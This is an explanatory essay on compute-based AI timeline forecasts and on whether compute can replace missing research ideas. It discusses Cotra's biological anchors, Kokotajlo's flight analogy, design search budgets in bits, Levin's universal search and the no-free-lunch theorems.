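# Can compute replace missing ideas in AI? Design search, experiments and compute-based timelines

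## How a compute-based forecast works and where missing ideas enter it

Compute is the arithmetic that a computer performs. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by running it on many examples and adjusting the parameters to improve its results. Training a large network takes an enormous amount of compute, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable systems in a fairly regular way. Some forecasters therefore predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much compute its training would take and in what year somebody could pay for it.

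An obvious objection to this method is that advanced AI may also need something nobody has thought of yet, such as a new architecture (the layout of the network), a new learning rule or a new way of training. Some authors call this missing ingredient "special sauce". If there is one, more compute helps only to the extent that it helps find the ingredient. Compute might substitute for the insight, as when a computer generates thousands of candidate designs, scores them and keeps the best. Or it might only enable the discovery, by letting researchers test ideas that they still have to come up with themselves. A forecaster who believes in substitution can estimate how much compute the search would take and when someone could buy that much. If compute only enables the discovery, the date also depends on when researchers have the right idea, so an estimate of compute isn't enough to forecast it.

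### The units

Forecasters measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is 25 times as much, or 1.4 OOMs, and companies have trained larger models since.

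Better methods reduce the FLOP that a given result requires. In image recognition, researchers cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of 44 in the years after 2012. Forecasters account for this algorithmic progress with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP and methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. The forecast therefore already counts ideas that improve efficiency, and one that cuts training compute tenfold adds one order of magnitude (OOM).

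### Cotra's question

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) is the most detailed early forecast of this type. Cotra wrote it while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra takes this to mean economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five. As a proxy, she used the training of a single model that would cause such a change if people ran many copies of it.

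Older forecasts estimated when a computer as powerful as the human brain would be cheap. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra associated them with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil and said that they tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had left out the larger cost, that of finding the program to run on such a computer. Her report tries to estimate that cost.

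Cotra's forecast estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much. Cotra uses "algorithms of 2020" loosely, allowing researchers roughly two to five years to design an architecture and a training procedure from what the field knew in 2020. The forecast therefore assumes a modest amount of invention. The compute estimate covers only the final training run. In 2020 a whole project, including preliminary experiments and researchers' salaries, cost something like 10 to 100 times as much as the final run, and Cotra expected that ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became more expensive.

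### The anchors

To estimate the compute requirement, Cotra looked for reference cases in biology, which she called anchors. Nearly all of them depend on an estimate of how much computation the brain does. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between nerve cells), each of which fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, the brain runs at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had examined this number at length, and it remains uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude.

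The anchor that requires the least compute is a human lifetime. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. At the brain's speed, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the estimate by a factor of 1,000, partly because people tend to build things less efficiently than nature does and partly because neural networks need far more experience than humans. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of play.

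The highest estimate is based on evolution. It counts all the computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries since neurons first appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Researchers disagree about whether evolution is a fair guide to how much compute such a search would need.

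Between the two she placed what she considered the likeliest cases, in which developers train a neural network of roughly brain size by roughly existing methods. The calculation is a product:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (horizon length) × (number of data points)

A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra set the first factor at 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. The number of data points grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. The horizon length is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it has done well. This is about a second for a model predicting the next word of a text, an hour for a student who works on a hard mathematics problem and then looks up the answer, and may be years for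 an animal that must survive and reproduce.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the neural-network case into three. The compute required is proportional to the horizon. Her middle case has a median horizon of about nine hours and a median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, so each additional second of horizon adds about 10³⁰ FLOP.

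Another anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and data points that each last years, as they did for evolution. Cotra then weighted each anchor by her probability that it comes closest to the true minimum.

| Anchor | Reference case | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
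| Genome | Brain-speed model with 750 million parameters | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | no estimate | 10% |

In a 2022 summary, Epoch AI gives 10³² and 10³⁷ for the short and long horizons and divides the 65% for neural networks a little differently. These differences are small compared with the whole distribution, which spans more than 20 OOMs. The weights are the least certain part. Cotra told Filan that almost all the criticism she received was about them. Some readers thought the lifetime anchor would be enough, while others thought nothing much below the evolution anchor would be.

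### From FLOP to a year

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered an optimistic price for 2020, the medium-horizon run would have cost 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, her colleague Holden Karnofsky estimated that training a model of this size on long tasks would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. In Cotra's forecast, three trends make such a run affordable. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a ceiling that differs by anchor. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by about six OOMs, and that from 2025 on, the largest sum anyone would spend on a training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

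While all three trends hold, they multiply affordable effective compute by about 8,000 per decade, or one OOM every 2.6 years. As a rule of thumb, an error of three OOMs in the estimated compute requirement therefore moves the forecast date by about eight years. Once prices and spending approach their limits, the same error moves the date by much more.

For each year, the model compares the distribution of compute requirements with the compute someone could buy that year. It gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040, and according to Astral Codex Ten, a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

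### A lack of ideas, priced in FLOP

The model has no separate term for what researchers do not know how to do, and instead represents that ignorance as a larger number of FLOP. When Cotra explained the anchors to Filan, she ranked them by how much of the design humans have to supply. Under the lifetime anchor, researchers can more or less write down the learning procedure with which a baby is born, so compute is needed only for the learning itself. Under the evolution anchor they cannot, so compute is needed for the whole search that produced the procedure. The genome anchor falls between the two, with a search that is about as efficient as ordinary machine learning. Before any adjustments, the lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ FLOP and the evolution anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP, so in this model not knowing how an infant brain learns adds 17 OOMs to the compute required.

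The long-horizon case contains the same move, though less obviously. Neural networks learn new skills far more slowly than people do, and Cotra thought it unlikely that researchers would hand-write a learning algorithm that matches humans. She expected them to use meta-learning instead, in which an ordinary training algorithm searches for a model that contains a better learning procedure. The training run then finds the missing ingredient, and the compute required depends on the horizon.

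Meta-learning had produced little by 2020. This could mean that an idea was missing, but Cotra calculated that a shortage of compute would be enough to explain the poor results. Suppose the task is to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a human does, so that one data point takes an hour. Suppose the model also needs 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which places it somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Her formula then gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million, which nobody would spend on learning video games. The calculation cannot rule out a missing idea, because either a missing idea or a shortage of compute would have led to the same poor results at 2020 budgets.

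Her treatment of low-compute outcomes has a similar ambiguity. She removed all probability below 10²³ FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, reasoning that a company would already have built a transformative model if one needed so little compute. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. The inference is good only if companies would have known what to run. If they had the money but lacked the recipe, they would not have built such a model either, and its absence would be little evidence of how much compute the right recipe needs.

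Only the last row of the table covers ideas that compute cannot replace. In one case Cotra described, a search space contains a transformative model, but every training method researchers could devise in a few years gets stuck on bad solutions. She put 10% on the requirement exceeding the evolution anchor, thought 25% defensible, and did not see how anyone could defend 50%. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar had used less compute than evolution used in one second, but was plainly more capable than the tiny jellyfish-like animals that first had neurons. When she computed dates, she treated this 10% as no transformative AI in this century. In the model, a missing idea therefore either can be replaced by some amount of FLOP or delays transformative AI beyond 2100.

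New ideas also enter the forecast through algorithmic progress, which the model treats as a steady fall in the compute required. The model doesn't explain what causes this fall, whether cleverer researchers, more of them, or the experiments they can run. Karnofsky, who relied on the forecast, grants in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method treats compute as if it were the only serious obstacle, and that there are probably others.

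Karnofsky replies to people who think fundamental breakthroughs are missing that they may be right and the forecast may still hold. He argues that its dates would be too early only if AI researchers couldn't make those breakthroughs over several decades, even with plenty of money, talent and processing power. That is a reasonable reply, but it relies on a different assumption than the anchors do. The evolution anchor assumes that search with enough compute can find the missing ingredient with hardly any insight, while Karnofsky expects people to find it with the help of compute. A forecaster could accept either claim and reject the other.

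## Four ways compute can stand in for an idea or help someone find one

Developers can use compute to search for a missing ingredient, to test researchers' ideas, and in two other ways. An example helps distinguish the four. Suppose advanced AI requires a still-unknown learning rule that lets a network learn from as few examples as a person does, and a developer with a great deal of compute wants to overcome this obstacle.

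The developer could run a design search. A program generates candidate learning rules, trains a small network with each, scores each rule by how few examples its network needed, and starts the next round from the best rules. If the search succeeds, it finds the ingredient, though people may have to study it before they understand why it works.

Or the developer could keep the existing learning rule and train a much larger network for much longer. This doesn't uncover the missing ingredient, but the larger network may do well enough without it, or may work with cruder designs, so that researchers need a smaller idea than the one they were missing.

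Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas they already have. A researcher might think of a learning rule and run it to see whether it works, how large a network it needs, and whether the gain reappears in a second run.

The developer could also run AI systems that do the researcher's work of reading the literature, proposing learning rules and writing the code to test them. Compute is then used to come up with ideas as well as to test them. A large project may use compute in all four ways at once, so its total spending on compute is weak evidence of whether compute is replacing ideas.

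### Holding ideas fixed

To separate substitution from enabling, freeze the stock of human ideas, multiply the compute, and ask whether the discovery comes sooner. The stock contains everything that people have proposed so far, tested or not, along with the search programs they have written. It does not contain the ingredient, because nobody has thought of it. If T(C, I) is the date of the discovery with compute C and a stock of ideas I, then compute substitutes for ideas between C and kC when

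T(kC, I) < T(C, I), with I held constant.

If the date stays the same, compute may still enable the discovery. We can test this by repeating the thought experiment while letting researchers go on having ideas at their usual pace. If the discovery now comes sooner with ten times the compute, a shortage of compute was slowing the researchers down, even though compute could not have done their work.

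| Use of compute | What more compute does if people have no new ideas | When the gain stops |
|---|---|---|
| Design search | Tries more candidates and may find the ingredient sooner | The search has covered its space, or the space never contained the ingredient |
| Scaling up | May make the ingredient unnecessary | Larger networks no longer improve on the weakness in question |
| Experiments | Clears the backlog of untested ideas, none of which is the ingredient | The backlog is empty |
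| AI systems that supply ideas | Produces more proposals, possibly including the ingredient | The systems repeat themselves, or there is too little compute left for testing |

The effect of adding compute can also depend on how much a team already has. A team might have 40 ideas a month worth testing, at 10²¹ FLOP per test. If its budget rises from 4 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²² FLOP a month, it can test all 40 ideas instead of four. Another tenfold increase would help less. The team could repeat the tests or run them on larger networks, which sometimes matters, but it would have no more ideas to test.

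Design search can behave in the opposite way, with almost no effect until the budget is large. Suppose that one candidate in a million contains the ingredient and that the program picks candidates at random. Trying 1,000 of them gives a 0.1% chance of success and trying 10,000 gives 1%, but a million tries give 63% and ten million make success almost certain. Whether compute can replace ideas therefore depends on the range of budgets considered. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, but an estimate from today's budgets may not hold for budgets a thousand times larger.

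### Kokotajlo's case for scale

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that compute can substitute for ideas by searching for them or by scaling up, and that scaling up is arguably more important. He also aimed to show that forecasters can reasonably start from one brain running for one lifetime, the reference case behind Cotra's lifetime anchor.

His reasoning is that improving certain variables makes a whole design problem easier. For flying machines, the variable was an engine's power relative to its weight, and for neural networks he thinks the variables are size and training time. If human-level AI turns out to be very hard to build at the scale of one brain and one lifetime, developers can repeatedly try again with ten times the parameters and ten times the training time. Each repetition takes about 100 times as much compute, or two OOMs. At the pace in Cotra's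 forecast, one OOM every 2.6 years, developers would have enough compute for another repetition about every five years.

He adds that making a failed design bigger does not make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would have stayed on the ground even with an engine 100 times as powerful. He claims instead that more designs work at a larger scale, so finding one takes less insight. Under the fixed-ideas test, scaling up therefore substitutes for an idea only if people have already thought of a design that works at the larger scale. Otherwise they still need an idea, though an easier one.

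Kokotajlo also disputes that the brain's complexity shows a lot is missing. Sceptics conclude that advanced AI is far off because the brain has many features that engineers cannot reproduce and that evolution took a very long time to produce. He replies that the brain would look just as complicated even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same work. A brain that size would use ten times the energy and have trouble getting through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times as long would give a young animal more chances to be eaten. Evolution therefore had good reason to add specialised modules and instincts, which an engineer with a large computer might be able to leave out.

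On this view, a feature of the brain counts against advanced AI arriving soon only if AI needs the feature and researchers would not work it out shortly after networks reached brain size. Kokotajlo applied this test to learning from few examples. He sketched an argument that jobs such as running a company or leading an army offer too little data for a slow learner, and that a few more orders of magnitude of compute would not make up for this. He thought the argument was good but had not checked its premises. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight required the energy efficiency of birds, or that steering would take a long time to solve. Aeroplanes turned out not to need that efficiency, and inventors solved steering.

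### Engines, wind tunnels and guesswork

To check the comparison with flight, Kokotajlo had a research assistant collect the power and weight of historical engines. The power-to-weight ratio improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. He had guessed that this ratio was the key variable before he saw the data. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade of its invention.

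This is one case, and he calls it weak evidence. Power or weight figures are missing for many engines in his data. He also estimates that human muscle delivers about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle. The first engines to match birds may therefore also have been the first that were much better than a pedalling pilot. If so, the timing fits the need for a good engine but doesn't show that birds were the right standard.

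The Wright brothers' own work shows what experiments added. According to NASA, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated from the data of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. They built a wind tunnel in their bicycle shop and made between 100 and 200 small steel wings for quick tests. NASA says they then picked about 30 of the best and changed one design variable at a time, measuring effects that included how lift depends on a wing's curvature and proportions. The results also showed that Lilienthal's data, which the brothers had come to distrust, were right.

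The Wright brothers tested over 200 wing shapes in their wind tunnel, according to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, an online history. It estimates that at their earlier pace of one glider a year, they might have needed several lifetimes to find a workable design. The tunnel tests took about two months, according to a National Park Service handbook on NPS History. Building and flying 200 gliders at one a year would have taken 200 years, about 1,200 times as long. Like experiment compute for AI researchers, the wind tunnel made each test faster, but the brothers still had to decide what to test.

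A blind search would have skipped that decision. If six features describe a wing and each can take ten values, there are a million possible wings. At the Wrights' rate of 200 every two months, testing them all would take more than 800 years. Varying one feature at a time takes about 60 tests, but it works only if the features don't interact much, and somebody has to judge whether they do. An automated search that kept the best wings and varied those would also need far fewer than a million tests. But no search over wing shapes, however long, would have found a way to steer the aircraft.

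Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had a better engine than the Wrights. Its first builder, Stephen Balzer, struggled to make it as light and powerful as Langley wanted, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*. After Langley's assistant Charles Manly redesigned it, the engine had the best power-to-weight ratio in the world until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture. Langley's last attempt to fly still failed on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights succeeded. He had built his aircraft by enlarging unpiloted models that flew in 1896. Shu-Aero's *Langley Aerodrome A*, which draws on the National Air and Space Museum, calls this a grave error because the models' aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-sized machine.

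Langley's failure fits the claim about the decade, since two groups with adequate engines attempted flight in the same month. It also shows that the best engine of its time could not make up for a bad airframe. But Kokotajlo was imagining an engine 100 times as powerful for its weight, which he thought would let people fly very simple designs even if the Wrights had never lived. His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor at each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a craft, and he withdrew the example but stood by the general point. The mistake suggests that even a crude design with power to spare may need an idea about stability.

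### The fusion objection

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay asked whether other technologies would support the opposite conclusion, and one suggested nuclear fusion. Decades of work on fusion have not produced a commercial power station. An optimist could have said that temperature and pressure were the key variables for a reactor, and that controlling the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, was a detail that stronger magnets would handle. If control was the real obstacle, improving temperature and pressure did not make up for the missing knowledge.

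He answered that control might well be a key variable for fusion, but that AI seemed more like flight. A more powerful engine makes an aircraft easier to control. Similarly, more compute can make up for a network's slow learning or make it possible to search over architectures. He guessed that a hotter and denser plasma is no easier to control, and he did not claim that the comparison was conclusive.

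A second reader, who knew more about fusion, thought it was not a counterexample. The sun produces little power for its volume, and a useful reactor has to produce far more, so matching the sun was never the right milestone. On this account, temperature and pressure largely determine progress, and control is a secondary problem, as wing shape was for flight. He accepted this. This reply removes the objection, but it also shows how easily a forecaster can pick the wrong milestone from nature, even after identifying the right variables.

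The second reader gave a harder example, microscopic robots that build copies of themselves. A machine that could place every atom exactly would let engineers build and test designs quickly, but they would still have to know what to build. The reader said such a machine would enable research rather than substitute for it, and suspected that compute mostly does the same in AI. He replied that AI suits automated search better than robotics does, because AI programs run on computers and many of their abilities can be tested there. With more compute, a developer can try more designs.

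The two then disagreed about how far a search budget goes. The compute for a search is the number of candidates multiplied by the compute spent on each:

C = N × c

If each candidate needs a lifetime of brain activity, 10²⁴ FLOP, then 10²⁷ FLOP is enough for 1,000 candidates. With only 10²⁴ FLOP in total, a search over a billion candidates leaves 10¹⁵ FLOP for each, about one second of brain activity. The reader argued that a forecaster cannot use the same compute for both brain-sized models and a wide search. He replied that the search could start once compute was about three orders of magnitude above the lifetime figure, which he expected soon after developers reached that figure.

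The reader answered that if 1,000 tries are enough, then either scaling up has already replaced most of the missing ingredient or little was missing to begin with, and the search only settles the remaining details. He agreed. Forecasts therefore can't rely on a search over a few very large models to find a big missing idea. To find a big idea by itself, a search has to try a great many candidates, and at any realistic budget most of them will be small.

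### Harder cases

Some procedures, such as the hyperparameter sweep, are hard to classify. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the network after each batch of examples. In a sweep, a computer tries many combinations and keeps the best. This resembles a design search, and more compute does find good settings sooner, even without new ideas. The sweep substitutes for an experienced engineer's sense of which settings will work. But every candidate is the same recipe with different numbers, so a sweep cannot produce a new learning rule. At most, engineers can learn from it that an existing recipe was fine and that people had been running it with bad settings.

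In a search over cells, people design the outline of a network as a stack of identical blocks, called cells, and list the operations that a cell may contain. A program then chooses the operations and how to connect them. If a cell has ten slots and each can hold any of eight operations, there are about a billion possible cells, far too many to try by hand. Compute can substitute for insight in finding the best cell for that outline, but more compute doesn't help the program find a better outline or an operation that nobody listed. Whether the program passes the fixed-ideas test therefore depends on what people count as the discovery.

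The line between design search and AI research blurs when a language model proposes changes to the code that trains another network. If the model only produces variations and an automatic score decides which to keep, this is design search with a good generator of candidates. A model that also reads the results, works out why something failed and chooses what to try next is doing a researcher's job. The fixed-ideas test applies to both, but holding the human contribution fixed takes some care. The model was trained on human writing, so some of its proposals will be ideas that people had already published, and those count as part of the existing stock. A person who picks out promising proposals, or rewrites the instructions after poor results, is adding new ideas. To learn whether compute is replacing insight, the developer would have to fix the instructions and scoring rule in advance, run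 ten times as many proposals, and see whether useful ones appear sooner.

If a search starts from basic mathematical operations and arrives at a training method that researchers have used for decades, this proves that the method was in the search space and that the score was good enough to pick it out. It doesn't prove that compute could have replaced the original insight, because the designers knew the method when they chose the operations, the test problems and the length of the programs, and any of those choices could have made it easier to find. A fair test would allow only ideas that predate the discovery, so it would have to establish whether people who had never seen the method would have set up the same search. Experimenters can't test that directly, but they can get closer by making the search space much broader than the known answer requires, or by choosing the test problems without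 regard to it. A search that finds something useful that nobody knew avoids this problem.

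## What a search over designs needs before it can find a missing ingredient

Enough compute will find a missing ingredient through design search only if four things are true:

1. The search space contains the ingredient.
2. The fitness signal rewards the ingredient, or steps towards it, at a scale the developer can afford to test.
3. The number of candidates the search must try, multiplied by the cost of testing each, fits the budget.
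4. Data or environments exist in which a candidate with the ingredient scores better than one without it.

Meeting one condition often makes another harder to meet. A wider search space is more likely to contain the ingredient but takes longer to search. A cheaper test lets the same budget cover more candidates but is more likely to rank them wrongly.

### What the search space leaves out

Designers of a search space exclude some designs even when they try not to. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) let a search build learning programs from 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level, to rely as little as possible on human judgment. Its search space still could not express convolution, the main operation in many image-recognition networks.

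Optimisers, the rules for changing a network's parameters during training, provide another example. Chen, Liang and colleagues point out in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) that some earlier searches for optimisers could not change how an optimiser tracks momentum, its running average of recent adjustments. Their own search found an optimiser that depends on such a change, so those earlier searches could not have found it with more compute.

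Suppose a developer puts 1,000 published techniques into a library and searches over every combination of ten. That gives about 3 × 10²³ combinations, nearly all untried. The search could find the missing ingredient if it is a new combination of known techniques, but not if it is a learning rule that nobody has published, because the library wouldn't contain it.

The obvious remedy is to widen the space until it must contain the ingredient, which makes the search more expensive.

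### Candidates, bits and budgets

A blind search picks candidates at random and learns nothing from the failures, so all that counts is how many it can try, which is the budget C divided by the cost c of each candidate. It helps to convert this number, N, into bits, where one bit is one yes-or-no design decision. Ten independent decisions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 designs, so N candidates cover about

bits = log₂ N = log₂ (C / c)

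A budget of 10³⁰ FLOP is 400,000 times the compute Google used to train PaLM. If testing each candidate design takes 10²⁰ FLOP, that budget covers 10¹⁰ candidates, enough for a blind search over about 33 bits, or yes-or-no design decisions. At 10²⁶ FLOP per candidate, it covers 10⁴ candidates, or about 13 bits. Each tenfold increase in the budget, or tenfold reduction in the compute per test, adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. At the pace in Cotra's forecast, a tenfold increase every 2.6 years, a blind search gains one more bit about every nine months.

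*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for judging new language-model architectures. The procedure trains each candidate at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, for a total of 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is enough if the candidate is similar enough to an existing model to reuse its training settings. For a less familiar design, the most thorough option tries four to six model sizes at each budget and, in the paper's example, 16 combinations of settings for each size. This takes 64 to 96 times as much compute, up to 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. A fair test of an unusual idea, the kind that a search for a missing ingredient is looking for, can therefore take up to 6.6 bits more compute than a test of a small variation on a known design.

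| Cost of testing one candidate | Candidates for 10³⁰ FLOP | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁰ | 33 |
| 1.4 × 10²² FLOP | 7 × 10⁷ | 26 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10⁶ | 20 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10⁴ | 13 |

These are small numbers compared with the size of an interesting search space. Chen and colleagues wrote optimisers as short programs in which each line applies one of 45 functions to some variables. Specifying a line that uses two of ten available variables takes about 12 bits. AdamW, the standard optimiser at the time, takes nine lines in this notation, or about 109 bits, not counting its numerical constants. A search that covers 33 bits could determine just under three of those lines.

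That comparison is too pessimistic, because many different programs do the same thing and a search needs only one that is good enough. The number of tries a blind search needs depends on the fraction of designs that are acceptable. If one in 2ᵇ is, the search needs about 2ᵇ tries, however large the space is.

Real and colleagues measured how often a random program learns to fit a straight-line relationship better than a hand-written one. They found a rate of one in 10⁷, or 23 bits, even though they allowed only the operations a known solution needs and fixed the programs' lengths to match it. They add that good programs for a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹², or 40 bits. They could search at such odds because the programs were tiny and one processor core tested thousands of them per second. Chen and colleagues tried more than 2 million random optimisers, about 21 bits, and the best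 was still much worse than AdamW.

Nobody knows what fraction of possible designs contain the missing ingredient for advanced AI. A blind search with 10³⁰ FLOP, at 10²⁰ FLOP per candidate, can test ten billion designs, so a forecaster who expects it to succeed is in effect claiming that at least one design in every ten billion contains the ingredient.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method that takes the widest possible search space, every program that a computer can run. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes how it works. The computer runs all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total time, so shorter programs get more. Whenever a program produces an answer, the computer checks it, and the search stops at the first correct one. If some program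 p solves the problem, the whole search takes at most

T = 2ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

Levin's search is the limiting case in which compute replaces all insight. Its user needs to know only how to recognise a solution. The method is also optimal in a technical sense, since it is slower than the best program p for the job only by the factor 2ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, which does not depend on the size of the problem. Theorists usually ignore constant factors, but this one matters to anyone who has to pay for the search.

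If running and checking a program of the right kind takes 10²⁰ FLOP, a budget of 10³⁰ FLOP reaches programs of about 33 bits, or roughly four characters of text. For a program of 100 bits, or about twelve characters, the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ alone is 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the search could exceed the budget even if each program took a single FLOP. Each additional character multiplies the compute required by 256. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies this constant factor as the reason the method has little practical use.

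Hutter found a way to replace the multiplying factor with a fixed number of extra steps. His algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, plus terms that hardly matter for large problems. But the fixed number of steps roughly doubles with every bit of the proof that the program is correct, and a 100-bit proof pushes it above 10³². The method also needs a formal specification of the problem, as Hutter accepts, and nobody has one for advanced AI.

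Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that the constant factor in universal search must be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet people prove theorems their ancestors never needed, so they must have general and quite efficient ways of guessing. Each bit the programming language wastes doubles the search time, so a fast universal search needs a language in which good ideas are very short. He suspects that the brain has something like such a language, but says this is only a feeling.

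If he is right, universal search is possible with little compute, but someone first has to find the language. A modern architecture takes only a few lines of code because people have spent years putting the ideas behind it into software libraries. A search that writes in a language with those libraries starts with those ideas.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a cleverer search procedure can't avoid these demands without knowledge of the problem. They apply to searches that pick candidates one at a time, see each one's score and never test the same candidate twice. All such searches do equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates, with equal weight on each.

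Suppose there are four designs, A to D, each of which either works or fails, and all 16 possible patterns of success and failure are equally likely. A search tests A and finds that it works. B still works in half of the remaining patterns, so the result for A gives no information about B, even if the two designs are nearly identical. A search that stays close to its best result so far therefore does no better than random choice.

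In real problems, unlike most of those the No Free Lunch theorems average over, similar designs usually get similar scores. The theorems don't show that automated search cannot work in general, though critics sometimes cite them as proof of this. Wolpert (2020), who helped prove the original results, stresses in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that they give no reason to treat all problems as equally likely. For him, the main lesson is that a search's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. He also warns that knowing real problems are not equally likely doesn't by itself tell anyone which search to use.

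Later work showed that the no-free-lunch theorems hold exactly only if every way of assigning the same set of scores to the candidates is equally likely. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* concludes that we can't expect this condition to hold. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) drops equal weights and favours patterns of scores that a short program can generate, a mathematical form of Occam's razor. Some searches do beat others under these weights, but the advantage is small, and under weak assumptions no computable procedure does much better than random choice. A general preference for simplicity is therefore not enough to make search efficient.

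*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. That is plausible for the tasks networks learn, but the performance of different architectures and learning rules may not have enough structure to guide a search towards an idea nobody has had.

### When the score rewards partial progress

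A search benefits most from a score that improves as candidates get closer to the goal. Suppose an ingredient takes 33 bits to specify and each test takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Blind search needs about 9 × 10³⁵ FLOP, nearly a million times the budget of 10³⁰ FLOP. But suppose the ingredient has three parts of 11 bits each, and the score rises whenever a candidate gets another part right. The search can then find the parts one at a time, with about 2,048 tries for each. That takes about 6,144 tries and 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is within the budget.

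If the score rises only when all three parts are in place, the search again needs 9 × 10³⁵ FLOP. The case for finding a large ingredient by search therefore depends on whether some of its parts are useful before the rest are added.

Real and colleagues found that an evolutionary search, which copies its best programs and changes them at random, was five times as efficient as random search on linear problems. Its advantage grew as the problems got harder, and on a non-linear problem random search found no solutions. Biological evolution is the best-known search of this kind, and Cotra's anchor for the compute it used is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

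### Prior knowledge

Designers can also shorten a search by directing it toward likely designs. *The New AI* explains that in the general form of Levin's method, search time is proportional to 1/P, where P is the probability the designers assign to the right program before the search starts. Ten bits of knowledge make the right design about 1,000 times more probable, which cuts the compute by a factor of about 1,000, or three OOMs. In this narrow sense compute can substitute for insight, but the compute required doubles with every bit of insight that is missing.

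Nearly every practical search relies on such knowledge. Chen and colleagues started theirs from AdamW rather than random programs. After evaluating 20,000 to 30,000 distinct programs per run, the search found programs that beat a tuned version of AdamW on small test tasks, whereas none of the 2 million random programs had matched AdamW.

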